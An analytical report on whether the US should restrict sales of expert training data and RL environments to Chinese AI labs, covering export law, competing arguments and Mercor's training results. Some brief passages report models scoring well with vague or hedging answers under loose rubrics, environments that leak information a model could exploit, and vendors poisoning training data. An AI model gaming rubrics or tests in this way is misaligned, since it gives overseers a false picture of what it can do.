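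Plain text is harder to classify. A file of tax questions with expert answers contains no instructions for a computer to carry out, so it is not software. The rules would cover it only if it counted as technology, meaning information needed to develop an item. A prosecutor could argue that a language model is an item and that nobody can develop one without training data. But technology usually means information about how to design or make the item itself, and a tax answer contains nothing about how to build a language model. No single dataset is indispensable either. The narrower reading seems more natural, but BIS has not publicly settled the question. A vendor that wanted to sell such a file to Zhipu would be wise to ask for a formal opinion first.

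Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Z.ai and that these helped improve GLM-4.6, a model released in September 2025. Zhipu was added to the list in January 2025, and Surge would have needed a licence to deliver code to a listed Zhipu company after that. But Kourabi and Patel's account does not establish when or how any delivery took place, which company received it, or whether Surge had a licence.

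The Entity List names particular organisations, so a vendor can send the same ordinary environment to an unlisted Chinese lab without a licence. But the vendor still needs a licence if it knows that the environment will end up with Zhipu.

Work done outside the United States is another gap. Hovde reports that several American companies run data-labeling operations in China to serve Chinese customers. If workers there produce a dataset that never passes through the United States and contains no controlled American material, the EAR generally does not apply to it, even though an American company collects the revenue.

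### Data about real people

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025, bars Americans from selling bulk sensitive personal data to China and a few other countries. It carries out an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024 under IEEPA, a law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The ban covers sales to any company organised under Chinese law or based in China, so it applies to all six large Chinese labs.

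The threshold for "bulk" differs by type of data, and it applies to the total a seller transfers to the same buyer over 12 months.

| Type of data | The ban applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
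| Names and numbers linked to other identifiers, such as a Social Security number with a device ID | 100,000 people |

The ban applies even to datasets with names removed. If a vendor pays radiologists to label X-rays from 12,000 American patients, it cannot sell the collection to Tencent, even if nobody could identify the patients. Some other dealings that would give a Chinese company access to the same data, such as employment and supplier contracts, are allowed if the American company follows federal security requirements.

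Most of what data vendors sell, however, is not about real people. Dagher points to section 202.249 of the rule, which excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. The law firm in Mercor's accounting task is invented, so its misclassified $23,500 is not anyone's personal information. A doctor's answer about an imaginary patient falls outside the rule for the same reason. But a vendor that built a simulated bank from real customer records would have to count the Americans in them.

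Personal data about the experts who write the material rarely puts a dataset over the thresholds. A file might include the names and email addresses of 300 lawyers, but the threshold for linked identifiers is 100,000 people, and contact details linked only to one another don't count toward it.

Voice and video could still come under the program. Its definition of biometric identifiers includes facial images and voice prints, and the threshold is more than 1,000 Americans. A dataset for teaching software to recognise people by their voices would clearly qualify if it had that many American speakers. It is less certain that recordings for teaching a model to understand speech would qualify, because the definition covers characteristics used to recognise or verify someone's identity. The definition also refers to data "enrolled in a biometric system", and it is arguable whether this phrase limits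 the whole list of identifiers or only the last entry.

The same recordings can also cross the threshold for precise location data. Suppose a vendor pays 1,500 Americans to film themselves cooking and cleaning so that a lab can train household robots. If their phones store exact coordinates in the video files and the vendor doesn't remove them, the collection contains precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. Deleting the coordinates would solve that problem, but the question about faces would remain. Vendors recruit in many countries, and recordings of people outside the United States generally don't count towards the totals.

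### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defense act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States, including firms that contribute to China's military through civilian work. The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025, and Tencent denied being a military company.

Appearing on the list does not stop a company from buying American goods, software or data. Legally, the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from mid-2027 the ban extends to buying their products through other suppliers, with some exceptions. A related law stops the Pentagon from contracting with firms that lobby for listed companies.

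A data vendor can therefore sell to Tencent and to the US Army at the same time. King reports that McCaul objects to vendors helping "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company". Turning that objection into law would require a new contracting rule aimed at the seller.

### What Washington has done about training data

Hovde raised the subject in her September 2025 white paper, almost a year before the Forbes investigation. Her main concern was foreign influence over American data companies. She called for requiring foreign investors in these companies to notify CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. She suggested that, in the meantime, the government could issue guidance stating that existing filing requirements apply to companies whose data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure.

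She also asked BIS to use its powers over foreign technology suppliers to keep American labs from relying on data companies controlled by a foreign competitor. Such a company could learn a lab's secrets or slip faulty examples into the lab's training data.

Hovde wrote of sales abroad that "much of this activity is outside of BIS authority". She wanted BIS to get to know the vendors, teach them the existing export rules and consider whether advanced data-management software needed new controls, but she did not ask for a ban. She also warned that the United States could lose the world market for training data to competitors if it pulled back too far.

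Congress was slower to take an interest in these sales. The eight findings in the Select Committee's report of April 2026 cover chipmaking machines, chips, cloud services, smuggling and the copying of American models, but not purchases of training data. In the same month Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese organisations that improperly copy American models by collecting their answers, as Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports. His bill addresses distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and is different from paying Mercor for tasks written by people, as a Chinese lab might do.

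After Forbes published its investigation in August, the sales became a political issue. Dagher proposed extending the Data Security Program to cover them. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered an October report warning that the trade threatened national security and America's lead in technology.

On 20 November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The same finding covers the extraction of capabilities from American models. An annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force may make it harder for vendors to claim that they know nothing of Zhipu's military connections. The headings of the report's recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese models and punishing illicit extraction, but none mentions data sales.

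As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the administration appears to have proposed a bill or rule aimed specifically at these sales. Commerce could still act against a shipment to Zhipu under existing regulations.

### China's own restrictions

Dagher says China's commerce ministry is reportedly consulting the AI companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending key training data abroad. He takes this as a sign that Beijing sees the data as a strategic asset. But consultation is an early step, and it is not yet clear what would count as key data.

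The ministry can already control some such transfers through its catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app to an American buyer. Hovde notes that the government also requires some Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China.

A limit on data leaving China would not directly stop a Chinese lab from buying a finished dataset from an American vendor. Custom orders could be harder, because the lab may need to send the vendor examples of its model's mistakes or samples of its training data. If the ministry treated these as key data, the lab might have to describe what it wanted without sharing them.

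## The case for restricting the sales

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, made the fullest argument for stopping the sales in an article dated 8 September 2026. That summer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. The White House was considering a ban on business use of Chinese models, and Congress was investigating American companies that used them. Dagher complained that policymakers had focused on chips and ignored the firms that supply training data.

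### Dagher's argument

His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Expert data is essential for training AI agents, and it is the scarcest ingredient.
2. A few American firms make most of it, and other firms can't easily replace them.
3. Having data that rivals lack is an advantage, which is why labs pay extra for exclusive access.
4. Chinese labs that lost access to American vendors would have to spend their own limited labour and computing power on replacements.
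5. The United States should therefore restrict sales of this data to Chinese AI companies.

The scarcity in the first premise is mostly of good work, since experts are fairly easy to hire. Dagher points out that the White House's AI Action Plan calls high-quality training data "a national strategic asset". As evidence that such data matters to Chinese labs, he quotes the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

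The second premise rests on the count in which four American companies hold over 75% of the market. Dagher thinks they won that share through years of repeat orders from the labs. A newcomer could hire the same lawyers and bankers and still deliver broken tasks, because it lacks that experience.

The evidence for the third premise is that exclusive data costs four to five times the ordinary price. At that rate, the $300,000 copy of Slack would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. This evidence is imperfect, because part of the extra money compensates the vendor for sales it gives up, and because an exclusive contract already keeps the data out of China. A ban would only matter for data that no American lab had bought exclusively.

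There is a good reply to this, although Dagher doesn't make it. Suppose that keeping an environment out of China is worth $200,000 to each of four American labs, and that the vendor would want $500,000 to give up its Chinese sales. No single lab would pay that, even though doing so would be worth $800,000 to the four together. A government rule could protect this shared interest.

The fourth premise is the most important because it holds even if the data can be replaced. Mercor's APEX-Agents suite took 256 professionals at least five days each, or at least 1,280 days of expert work. A Chinese lab that buys a similar suite avoids that work. Because the vendor has already generated and graded the data, the lab also doesn't have to divert computing power from training its models to do so.

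Bad data also wastes chip time. Dagher writes that a lab that buys low-quality data may have to throw away the training run. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so if 3,000 of a lab's 10,000 tasks are broken, the lab wastes about $7 million. This loss matters more to a lab with few chips, so good data is especially valuable to the companies that chip controls are meant to hold back.

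Dagher accepts that some data will reach China whatever the rules are. He compares this to chip smuggling, which nobody treats as a reason to export the best chips. He thinks a rule is worthwhile if it raises Beijing's costs. He also objects on principle to American firms helping Chinese AI "on the backs of U.S. talent". That objection would hold even if the data had little effect on Chinese models.

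### The spillover argument

Vendors learn from their American customers, and they can use what they learn when they work for Chinese ones.

Suppose OpenAI orders a set of legal tasks and finds that its model is earning high scores with vague memos. Its researchers work out that the rubrics are too loose and ask the vendor for criteria that name an exact clause or sum. The vendor rewrites the rubrics, OpenAI trains again, and the memos improve. OpenAI has paid for the experts and computing power it took to learn this. The next time the vendor writes legal tasks, whether for its catalogue or for Tencent, it will write tight rubrics from the start. Tencent benefits without seeing any of OpenAI's files, and the vendor may not have broken any contract.

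Roko's Basilisk presents the sales as a gap in the chip controls, which limit a Chinese lab's computing power "without limiting how much knowledge it can acquire". If the same suppliers work for American and Chinese labs, an improvement that an American lab paid for can help its Chinese competitor.

Vendors learn things about a lab that they could pass on. They see from its orders where its model is weak, and, as Hovde describes, they also work alongside the lab during training and help build the systems that feed data to the model. She worried about foreign investors getting this knowledge, but under the spillover argument, vendors could pass it on just by selling data to Chinese labs.

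The labs also treat what vendors know as sensitive. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor's systems through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. In response, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Kannegieter cautions that it is unclear how much the hackers learned about the labs' methods, as opposed to details about the experts. The labs' alarm is reasonable evidence that vendors hold valuable secrets, but not that they build those secrets into products for other customers.

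If the spillover argument is right, the size of a vendor's Chinese business is a poor guide to the harm its sales do. Mercor gets nearly all its revenue, and so nearly all its experience, from customers outside China, but it could use that experience to fill even a small Chinese order. Off-the-shelf data is as much of a concern as custom work, because a vendor would naturally reuse what it has learned when making datasets for its catalogue. Dagher aims his proposed rule at data made to a customer's specification, so the rule might miss some off-the-shelf sales.

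The argument is weaker where the knowledge is already public. Mercor has published an account of the faults it found in its environments and how it fixed them, which any Chinese lab can read for free.

### The quarrel over Mercor

In early December 2026, two of Mercor's competitors criticised it for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова, who cites Forbes. They were Ali Ansari, who runs Micro1, and a founder of Scale AI. Her headline contains the more serious accusation that Mercor sold China data belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic. Foody confirmed the Chinese sales, putting them at under 1% of Mercor's revenue, but denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

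A vendor could in principle help a Chinese lab copy an American model by selling it that model's answers. Vendors use leading models to generate data, so a dataset might contain text that Claude or GPT wrote, and a lab that trained on it would be practising a form of distillation. Handing over tasks that OpenAI had commissioned would be a different offence, closer to selling a customer's property. Foody's denial, as Куликова reports it, is about copying models. Even if it is true, Mercor could still be selling Chinese labs new tasks that are better because of its work for OpenAI. The under-1% figure does little to rule that out.

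Both critics would gain if Mercor lost customers. Micro1 recruits experts for the same kind of work as Mercor but is much smaller, with about $100 million in annual recurring revenue in late 2025. Neither Micro1 nor Scale is among the nine vendors that ChinaTalk linked to Chinese labs, so a ban would probably cost them less than it would cost Mercor.

Scale also brought a lawsuit in 2025 involving Mercor and a former employee who had moved there. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that the suit concerned an unnamed client whose contract would be worth millions of dollars to Mercor. Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, was still using Mercor at the time for its main superintelligence team. In Scale's favour, its objection to the trade isn't new, since it refused ByteDance in 2024.

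Foody has good reason to make Mercor's Chinese business sound small and harmless, because almost all of the company's revenue comes from American customers, some of which compete directly with the Chinese labs. He also has reason not to promise to end that business, since The Information reported that Mercor has plans for an Asian office.

These motives are a reason to be careful with the disputed claims, especially the one about OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, but not to doubt the sales themselves, which Foody confirmed even though it was against his interest.

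### McCaul's demand

McCaul, the Texas congressman, asked for something narrower at the end of August. He told King that a company that wants to do business with the US government should not also help a Chinese military company on the Pentagon's list build better AI. He complained that the country was spending billions to protect its lead while American companies "package up our best human expertise" and sell it to firms with ties to the Chinese military.

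King also paraphrases him as saying that vendors must stop working for China altogether if they want government contracts. This is much broader than the quoted demand, which a vendor could meet while still selling to Chinese labs outside the Pentagon's list. The broad version has spread further in English, and People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, repeats it. 观察者网 is just as hostile to McCaul but reports the condition about listed companies. It also accuses American politicians of trying to extend the restrictions from chips to data and talent, which fairly describes what Dagher wants.

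McCaul's argument is partly about whom the government should pay. A taxpayer could agree with him that the Army shouldn't hire a company that also works for a firm the Pentagon considers part of China's military effort, even without believing that expert data is scarce or that Chinese labs would struggle to replace it.

His demand would most affect vendors that value government work more than their Chinese sales. Surge's reported contracts with the Army and Air Force were small, and a vendor in that position might give them up to keep a large customer like Tencent. Mercor, with little Chinese revenue and a new federal contract, would probably choose the government work.

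### What each position would forbid

| Position | What it would forbid | What vendors could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A complete ban | All sales of training data to Chinese labs | Sell to labs in other countries |
| Dagher's proposed rule | Direct sales to Chinese AI developers on a new government list | Sell to other buyers after checking who owns them and what they will train |
| McCaul's demand, as quoted | Holding government contracts while helping companies on the Pentagon's list | Keep those customers by giving up government work |

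Dagher's reasoning would support a complete ban, because none of his premises depends on which Chinese lab is buying. His rule, however, would cover only labs on a list separate from the Pentagon's list and the Entity List. Listing all six large labs would stop most of the known trade, but Alibaba or Moonshot might be able to go on buying if officials listed only labs with documented military ties.

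McCaul's demand would not affect a vendor that has no federal contracts and sells coding environments to Tencent. Dagher's rule would stop those sales if Tencent were on the new list, and a complete ban would stop them either way.

### The facts in dispute

Dagher's argument depends on American data making Chinese models noticeably better. His only direct evidence for this is SemiAnalysis's judgment about two models. The labs' willingness to pay for the data is indirect evidence, but a company can pay a lot for something that turns out to be of little use.

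His argument also depends on Chinese labs having trouble finding a substitute, whether from their own staff, Chinese vendors, vendors in other countries or distillation. A higher price alone would hardly slow them down, because even if replacing $500 million of American data cost twice as much, the extra money would be tiny beside what Chinese companies spend on AI infrastructure. The restriction would have to cause problems that are harder to solve with money, such as months of delay, a shortage of reliable graders or lost time on scarce chips.

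A rule would also have to reduce the amount of training data that reaches China. Dagher thinks this is realistic because each vendor has only a handful of well-known customers, while an AI company serves millions of people. The rule's effect would depend on whether Chinese labs could buy through subsidiaries or middlemen that vendors don't recognise.

The spillover argument depends on how much of what vendors learn from American labs ends up in the products they sell to Chinese labs, which is still unclear. It also depends on whether Chinese labs could learn the same things from published research or by hiring people who have worked for the vendors.

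McCaul's position depends on a link between commercial AI and the Chinese military. Tencent denies being a military company, and a model that is good at accounting or spreadsheets has obvious civilian uses. But if the armed forces use the same general-purpose models, even a model's skill at ordinary office tasks could help them somewhat.

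## The case against restricting the sales

Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restricting the sales would damage American open-source AI. According to Roko's Basilisk, he argues that only two or three labs could survive such a rule, because only they can afford to build their own networks of experts. AI Engineer's conference profile, *Sean Cai*, says he writes *State of Data*, an investigation of how models acquire professional skills. He is also an investor and did a residency in reinforcement learning at Prime Intellect, which works on open models. He knows the market well and probably benefits when it grows.

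### Cai's open-source argument

Open-source labs publish their models for anyone to download and run. Some of them buy from the same vendors as OpenAI. 茄子 lists Reflection AI, a young American lab that set out to build open models, among Mercor's customers. A lab like this can't expect the leading labs to share their data. Staheli (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American developers treat data as intellectual property, and that business incentives and fear of liability discourage them from sharing it.

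The short version of Cai's argument skips some steps, which are probably as follows. Suppose a dataset costs $1 million to build and each buyer will pay $150,000 for a copy. Six American buyers would bring in only $900,000, so the vendor wouldn't build it. Two Chinese buyers would raise the total to $1.2 million, enough to make it profitable. If a rule bars sales to those two, the vendor doesn't build the dataset. OpenAI can still spend $1 million on its own version, or have the experts it hires directly write one, but the open-source lab has only $150,000 to spend and has to go without.

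Fewer buyers would also make exclusive deals more attractive to vendors. One exclusive sale earns about as much as four or five ordinary ones, and a vendor without Chinese customers will find it harder to make that many. It may instead sell exclusively to one rich lab, and the open-source lab would lose access that way too.

How much this matters depends on the Chinese share of the market for finished datasets. Chinese labs accounted for 2% of Mercor's total revenue in the spring. If they bring in only that share of the revenue from each finished dataset, losing them will rarely change whether a vendor builds it. Their share of finished dataset sales could be much higher, since such data suits them well, but Mercor's figures don't separate out those sales.

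The argument also hardly applies to the most open projects. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes training data along with its models, and it couldn't publish files that a vendor forbids buyers to share.

### Americans who build on Chinese models

Another open-source argument is that American developers benefit when Chinese models improve. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Mercor itself used a Qwen model to demonstrate its training tasks. If American data makes the next Qwen better at spreadsheets and Alibaba publishes it, an American startup that builds on Qwen gets the improvement for free.

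White, the Linux Foundation's global chief technology officer for AI (Liang 2026, *China's AI labs are exporting innovation back to Silicon Valley*), makes this argument about distillation in *Eight Days in China*. He points out that distilling American models has mainly benefited Chinese open-source models, which American companies are now adopting. He thinks a House bill against the practice would hurt Americans who work with these models at least as much as it would hurt the Chinese labs.

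The argument applies to purchased data only if the data improves Chinese models and the labs keep publishing them. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to accept Dagher's premise that American data makes Chinese models noticeably better, though they can still disagree with him about whether that is bad for the United States.

Nearly 200 startups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government in the summer to oppose limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (People's Daily Online, 2026). People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, presents the letter as a vote of confidence in Chinese AI. But asking to use the models is different from asking that American vendors be free to help train them.

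Both open-source arguments are strongest against a complete ban. If the ban covered publication as well as sales, an American lab might need permission to post an RL environment where a Chinese lab could download it. Dagher's proposal would avoid this by exempting open-source environments and public datasets.

His rule would still remove the Chinese buyers in Cai's argument, and it would make vendors check who owns every other customer and what the data will train. These checks would burden a vendor with 15 employees more than they would burden Mercor, while a lab that employs its own experts would avoid them. An open-source lab might also have trouble passing the check on what the data will train, since Chinese labs can download its models. McCaul's demand would probably harm open-source labs the least, because vendors without government contracts could ignore it.

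### A small and lawful trade

Mercor's main defence is that its Chinese business is small, under 1% of revenue by Foody's latest figure. 观察者网 makes the same point, complaining in a headline that American politicians can't tolerate even 2%. The sales are also mostly lawful, and Roko's Basilisk considers this the reason none of the vendors that answered Forbes denied them.

That is a good answer to anyone who accuses the vendors of being underhand, but a weaker one to Dagher, who wants to change the law because it allows the sales. The argument also doesn't cover sending software to Zhipu without a licence. And data that brings in a small share of Mercor's revenue can still be useful to the buyer.

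Vendors could reasonably defend treating data as a commodity and selling it to "whoever is buying", a practice that Scale AI's Max Fenkell criticises in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026). Companies in most industries sell ordinary products abroad unless the government objects, and officials know more than a sales team about which customers work with the Chinese military. Scale has turned down revenue under its own policy while its rivals kept selling, so a vendor that wants to keep selling until one rule binds everyone has a fair point about competition, though not about security.

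Fenkell wants every vendor that serves the American military to adopt Scale's standard, which would also help Scale compete for military work. He says the House committees behind November's joint report recommended that Congress examine the sales, so the defence that the sales are lawful may not last.

### Lost sales and Chinese competitors

Opponents of chip controls argue that cutting China off from American products pushes it to develop its own. In 2024 The Information reported that American AI researchers were increasingly making this argument about AI. It cited DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese coding model whose maker said it beat the best American models on several standard tests. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, now applies the argument to data, saying American restrictions have strengthened Beijing's resolve to become self-reliant.

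The worry about restricting data sales is that the lost American sales would finance Chinese vendors. If Chinese labs really spend $500 million a year with American vendors and moved half of it to domestic suppliers, those suppliers would gain $250 million annually. That would be a large increase for an industry in which one company reached a $1 billion valuation on orders of $30 million. Even if the labs spend only $200 million a year, moving half of it would give this young industry another $100 million.

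Dagher's own reasoning strengthens the worry. He thinks American vendors became good at their work through years of repeat orders from demanding labs. A ban would send more orders to Chinese vendors, who could presumably learn the same way.

Some of the lost orders would go elsewhere. Appen, an Australian company, already serves Chinese model builders, and the Chinese labs could make more data themselves. The labs already support domestic vendors, and a ban would speed up the competition from them. 硅星人 describes reports from September that UniPat, a Chinese data startup less than a year old, was negotiating a round of about $300 million, with Alibaba expected to lead and Tencent to take part.

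People who make this argument about chips often add that selling to China keeps it dependent on American products. That claim applies poorly to data. Switching away from Nvidia's chips is hard because programmers have spent years writing software for them, but a lab can buy one dataset from Mercor and the next from a Chinese vendor. Palazzolo doubts that data startups have any lasting advantage, and if she is right, selling to Chinese labs now won't keep them as customers later.

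Even chip sales haven't guaranteed that China will depend on American suppliers. Weeks after Nvidia reached a deal with President Trump to sell chips in China, the Chinese internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to suspend their purchases, citing data security (Liu, *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*). Beijing could also order Chinese labs to stop buying from American data vendors, since the vendors learn about a model's weaknesses from a lab's custom orders.

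The record on chips doesn't show that restrictions must backfire, either. Staheli judged in April 2026 that the controls had been reasonably effective at keeping Chinese models behind the American frontier, although Chinese labs were closing the gap by adapting. A data restriction might likewise slow Chinese labs at first and leave them with better domestic suppliers a few years later.

### What professionals may do with their own knowledge

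Data vendors sell the expertise of lawyers, doctors and engineers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk points out that a rule would have to specify which kinds of professional expertise a person may sell abroad, "a line no democracy has ever had to draw". This is a reasonable argument against restriction, although the newsletter argues that only a rule can end the trade and raises the problem as a difficulty for governments.

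An American tax lawyer can write a textbook that engineers at Tencent read, teach Chinese students, and advise Alibaba on its American taxes for a fee. Under a complete ban, she might not be allowed to write the same explanations as training answers for Alibaba's model. The government would be restricting her work because of what a model might learn from it, even though her knowledge is harmless in these other uses and much of it is already in print.

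The United States already restricts some kinds of expert help to foreigners. The 2022 limits on supporting Chinese chip production apply to engineers' own skills, and American arms-export rules require a licence to train foreign forces. But those rules cover weapons and a few technologies with clear military uses. A rule covering tax law or hospital paperwork would restrict far more ordinary professional work.

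How much freedom the lawyer loses depends on whom the rule covers. Dagher's rule targets the sale of data as a service, partly to avoid First Amendment problems. Under it, the lawyer could keep writing for Mercor's other customers, and since Chinese labs bring in so little of Mercor's revenue, she might not notice the difference. If Tencent hired her directly, a regulator would have to decide whether one person writing rubrics is selling an "AI development service". Exempting individuals would protect her, but it would also let Tencent hire hundreds of lawyers individually.

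Many of the experts aren't American. Roko's Basilisk notes that contractors in dozens of countries do this work, so a rule on American vendors could cost a doctor in Kenya some income even though she has no say in American law.

Professionals may also want the freedom to refuse work. Surge and AfterQuery don't disclose their customers, so an engineer who objects to helping Tencent may have no way to know she is doing so. A requirement to tell experts which lab will use their work would let them decide for themselves. It would be much milder than a ban, but vendors would probably dislike it because their customers value secrecy.

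### The response from China

Global Times published *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) on 1 September, two days after McCaul's remarks. The piece is a state-media commentary and is best read as advocacy for Beijing's position. The newspaper describes a division of labour in which American companies supply high-end expert data and Chinese companies supply cheap basic labeling and local-language data. It argues that splitting this market would force everyone to pay more.

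The commentary's best point is its warning that foreign investors and partners will trust American technology companies less if politicians use government contracts to make the companies drop customers. Mercor plans an office in Asia, according to The Information, and it will want customers outside China too. A Korean lab choosing a vendor for a long project might reasonably worry that Washington could stop the work. A short, published list of banned customers would worry the lab less than unpredictable pressure from individual politicians.

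Other parts of the commentary support the case for restrictions. Global Times calls professionally labelled data "a core production resource" for training models, which is close to Dagher's first premise. If losing American data would make Chinese labs pay a much higher price, that is the result Dagher wants. The newspaper counters that restrictions encourage Chinese innovation, but it gives no evidence of how long Chinese data companies would take to catch up.

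Its claim that China has "kept an open door" to AI cooperation is doubtful. In testimony to the same commission as Staheli, Cory (2026) describes Chinese rules that require companies to classify their data, keep it in the country and seek approval before moving it. China's commerce ministry has also reportedly discussed keeping key training data in the country, which would add to these limits.

观察者网 ends its article with the Chinese government's general position that AI doesn't belong to the great powers and should not become a contest between them. In the related dispute over distillation, China's commerce ministry countered in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Neither statement is about the sale of training data.

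In remarks quoted by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong, a professor at the Shanghai university, predicts that further American pressure on Chinese models will turn the race to catch up with closed American models into a contest built around a global open-source ecosystem. She was talking about models, but a data ban could have a similar effect by giving Chinese labs more reason to share environments with one another. Xiaomi has already published environments for its MiMo model. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that their quality was poor and that two thirds leaked information through their records of past code changes.

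### The facts that would decide these arguments

Cai's argument holds only if Chinese buyers pay for enough off-the-shelf data that some datasets would not exist without them, and if open-source labs also buy those datasets. The first condition probably fails if Foody's figure of under 1% is typical of the market. Sales figures for AfterQuery's catalogue would be a better test, because Chinese customers appear to make up a larger share of that company's business.

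The argument about Americans who build on Chinese models depends on whether purchased data improves those models and whether Chinese labs keep releasing their best work.

Even if the trade is tiny by American standards, a ban could still finance Chinese competitors, since the same money means much more to a Chinese startup. The size of this effect depends on how much of the money would go to Chinese vendors and how quickly they would improve. CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, describe the environments that domestic vendors supply to the leading Chinese labs as unreliable. If that remains true, a ban would leave the labs with worse data for years, but if the vendors improve by filling the extra orders, the delay would be shorter and the United States would face new competitors.

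## Whether the purchased data makes Chinese models better

Dagher's case for restriction assumes that American training data makes Chinese models noticeably better. Mercor has published an experiment that tests whether this kind of data improves a model. It is harder to establish whether the sales improved Kimi, GLM or Qwen, because the Chinese labs don't disclose what they bought or how it affected their models.

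### Mercor's experiment on a Qwen model

Mercor repaired its faulty PowerPoint tool and ran its 32-task trial to prepare for a much larger run. In that run, the engineers used RL to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 tasks from Mercor's off-the-shelf catalogue. The tasks cover management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Mercor reported on 1 September 2026 that the model solved 27.29% of the 480 APEX-Agents test tasks on its first attempt, up from 16.11% before the training. None of the simulated companies or prompts in the training set appears in the test, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers.

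A smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, gained about as much and overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the same test.

A Chinese lab could do much the same thing, because the data came from the catalogue, the models were Chinese and the training software was free. People in the trade told Barber and Denain that tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost about $0.4 million to $3.9 million, plus the cost of computing power.

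Two earlier reports also described gains. In January, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score and tripled its score in corporate law. In February, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) described how the company Applied Compute trained Z.ai's GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The trained model took first place in corporate law on Mercor's leaderboard. Mercor sells the data and wrote the test in all three cases.

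The September experiment did not compare the experts' tasks with cheaper data. Post-training added 10 to 12 points, but the tasks, the algorithm and the computing power produced that gain together. Mercor concludes that the data mattered more than the algorithm by comparing this total with the 3.9 points added by the best single change to the algorithm. To isolate the value of the experts' work, the engineers would have had to train the same model for just as long on tasks written by a language model. If those tasks had added 8 points, the experts' work would account for only 2 to 4.

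Mercor also changed the test a week later. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) says the new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Some of the gain on the old version may therefore have come from learning to hedge, though it is unclear how much.

### Whether the gain carries over to other work

A model trained on 1,928 of Mercor's tasks may only have learned to use Mercor's tools. To check this, the engineers removed the special tools for documents, email and chat and ran the trained models in OpenCode, a popular setup in which a model works by writing code and handling files. The models kept most of their improvement, and the small model kept more of it than the large one.

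The training also raised both models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line computing tasks unrelated to law or banking. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which consist of hard academic questions, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error.

The tasks seem to have taught the models how to work through a long job with files and tools, which also helps with other kinds of work. They did not make the models better at difficult science. A Chinese lab that bought this catalogue could expect a better office assistant and a somewhat better coding agent, but probably not a model that is better at physics.

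Other developers have had similar results with their own environments. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model trained with a simulated server full of software tools. Its score on MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from about 48 to 56. After that, further training raised the model's partial credit but not its official score, which counts only the tasks where it passes a threshold. Mercor took the nearly straight upward line in its January run as a sign that more data would keep helping, but the Nemotron result is a reason to doubt that such steady improvement would last long.

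### Surge, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6

The claim that Surge's environments greatly improved Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 is based on what Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026. Their evidence is the general observation that when a company advertises its model as better at making PowerPoint decks or Excel sheets, the improvement comes directly from additional RL.

That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Surge contributed, because a lab can build its own environments for additional RL. Kourabi and Patel follow the industry closely and may have sources they can't name, so their belief deserves some weight. But they cite no contract or dataset, and they don't compare either model with and without Surge's material.

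They also describe most Chinese labs as still early in scaling up RL. They estimate that Qwen was spending only about 5% as much computing power on post-training as on pre-training. A lab that does little RL gains little from RL environments, so the estimate weakens their claim about Surge. It doesn't disprove the claim, because it covers Qwen and not Kimi or GLM. A low percentage also doesn't rule out a good model, since they think Google spent less than 5% on post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch.

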